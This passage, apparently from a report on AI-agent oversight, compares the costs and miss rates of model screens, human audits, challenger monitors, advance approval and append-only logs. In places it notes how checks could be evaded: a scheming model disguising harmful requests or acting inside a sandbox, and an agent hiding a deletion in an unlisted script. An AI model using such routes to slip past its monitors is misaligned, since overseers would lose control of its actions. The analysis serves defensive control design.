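- **Models:** list prices without discounts. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a check of this size at $0.0007 with Claude Haiku 5.5, $0.028 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.056 with Claude Fable 5.2. At the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, it costs $0.014 with GPT-6.2 Sol.
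- **People:** $120 an hour, so a five-minute review costs $10 and a ten-minute dispute $20. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* gives median pay of $62.11 an hour in 2025, which the example roughly doubles to cover overheads.

The screen has two stages, with the false-alarm rates that Anthropic measured.

| Cost | Assumed quantity | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 100,000 records, about 2 GB | $1 |
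| Screen, first stage | 100,000 checks by Haiku 5.5 | $70 |
| Screen, second stage | 8,500 checks by Opus 5.5 | $238 |
| Flagged cases | 400 reviews by people | $4,000 |
| Random audit | 1,000 reviews by people | $10,000 |
| Challengers' reading | 100,000 checks by GPT-6.2 Sol | $1,400 |
| Disputes | 50 | $1,000 |
| Delay | 450 actions held for an hour, at $1 each | $450 |
| **Total** | | **$17,159** |

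People's time accounts for 87% of the total cost, so the number of cases that reach a person matters far more than the price of the models. Without the second stage of the screen, people would review 8,500 flagged cases at a cost of $85,000. The second stage saves about $81,000 of that. But if it also makes the screen ten percentage points more likely to miss a bad action, as in Anthropic's test, the saving isn't worth it when a single missed action would cost more than about $800,000.

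Some companies send far fewer cases to people. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of its own coding agents over about five months and sent about 1,000 conversations to people. If one case in 10,000 went to people, reviewing flagged actions would cost $100 instead of $4,000. A low rate could also mean the monitor misses a lot.

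A single bad action escapes every check in the example if the screen misses it, the audit doesn't select it and the challengers miss it. If the checks are independent, the probability is

0.2 × 0.99 × 0.5 = 9.9%

If the challengers miss everything that the screen misses, they add nothing, and the probability is 0.2 × 0.99 = 19.8%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence on which figure is closer. In that study, 1,053 paid testers each used a coding agent that asked permission to act, and at some point the request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic screen blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the screen missed, but would have stopped about 16 if the two kinds of error were independent. Adding a person therefore reduced the share of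 commands that got through from 11.0% to only 10.4%.

If the challengers in the example were weaker in the same proportion on faults that the screen missed, they would catch 19% of those faults instead of half, and the bad action would escape 16% of the time. But that proportion comes from people clicking through permission requests in a test environment, and it might differ for checkers whose only job is to find faults.

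### Where more money helps

The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example at a time. In one case, Opus 5.5 replaces the two-stage screen and reads every record. It is assumed to catch 90% of faults with the same number of false alarms.

| Change | Change in cost | One bad action escapes, if independent | If challengers share the screen's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.9% | 19.8% |
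| No random audit | −$10,000 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Audit 10% | +$90,000 | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| Audit 50% | +$490,000 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Add a second, equally good set of challengers | +$2,450 | 5.0% | 19.8% |
| Opus 5.5 reads every record | +$2,500 | 5.0% | 9.9% |

The 1% audit costs the most in the example, yet it reduces by only a tenth of a percentage point the chance that a single bad action escapes. Raising the audit rate enough to halve that chance would cost about $490,000, while the better screen would halve it for about $2,500. A second set of challengers costs about the same as the better screen but helps only if they catch bad actions that the screen misses.

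The better screen's advantage depends on the assumed 90%. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and users' intentions, but they don't say by how much. False alarms could also cancel out the saving, since each additional 0.1% of harmless actions flagged costs $1,100 in reviews and delay.

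The random audit is still useful for estimating how common violations are, which may take only a few hundred reviews. Models can do some of this work at a much lower cost than human reviewers. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of 500 detailed audits of test tasks by Claude Opus 4.7 at $200 to $400, or 40 to 80 cents each. But an overseer who replaces all the human reviews with model audits will miss whatever the models overlook.

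### Two plainer plans for the same money

The overseer could instead spend the same $17,159 on a better screen, with no audits or challengers. Having Fable 5.2 read every record would cost $5,600, leaving enough for people to review about 1,050 flagged actions. To beat the combined checks, the screen would have to catch more than 90.1% of faults if those checks are independent, or more than 80.2% if the challengers share the screen's misses. Screens already in use come close to the higher figure in their developers' tests. The one that Trębacz and colleagues describe caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions.

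The other plan keeps the lightweight screen and has people approve a small class of dangerous actions in advance. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified 0.8% of about a million sampled tool calls as irreversible. At that rate, the example would include 800 irreversible actions, and people would have about seven minutes to consider each one within the budget.

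The comparison depends on whether an action can be undone, because audits and challengers usually come too late to prevent irreversible harm. The table assumes that both screens block an action before it runs, that Fable 5.2 catches 90% of faults, and that careful approvers catch 80% of what the cheap screen passes.

| Plan | Irreversible bad action takes effect | Reversible bad action escapes notice |
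|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 20% | 9.9% to 19.8% |
| Better screen on everything | 10% | 10% |
| Cheap screen and advance approval | 4% | 20% |

Advance approval is the best of the three at preventing irreversible harm if people pay attention. If approvers caught only about 5% of the screen's misses, as Anthropic's testers did, the 4% in the table would become 19%. The testers also got worse with repetition, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. That makes sense if the requests are rare and the approver has time to read them.

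Software can keep human approvals rare. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 ran in a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can change. A separate model reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At the example's prices, using Opus 5.5 to review the same share of 100,000 actions, or 7,200, would cost about $200. Having people approve them instead would cost $79,200 in reviews and delay. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't protect against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

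An agent must also be unable to bypass the approval step. If it can run any program, it can hide a deletion in a script that nobody has listed as dangerous. Having the database itself refuse unapproved deletions is safer.

### When an ordinary log is enough

None of the results in this example depend on distributed-ledger technology. Adding Merkle roots, bonds or availability sampling would not help the screen detect more faults or help challengers notice what it missed. The savings in the study by Zhang and colleagues required nothing more elaborate than a log in a separate environment, where agents could add entries but couldn't read or change earlier ones.

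The ledger machinery adds nothing to such a log when a single organisation runs the agents, stores all the records, trusts the people who keep them and doesn't need to prove anything to outsiders. In that setting, a challenger is a second monitor, and a dispute is an alert that someone reads. Repeated halving is unnecessary because the alert already identifies the record. Even if halving and fraud proofs reduced the cost of every dispute to zero, the total cost in the example would fall by only 6%.

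Even an overseer worried that an employee might alter the log needs only a daily hash stored where that employee can't change it, which costs almost nothing. The $17,159 would be better spent on a stronger screen and careful approval of the 800 irreversible actions.
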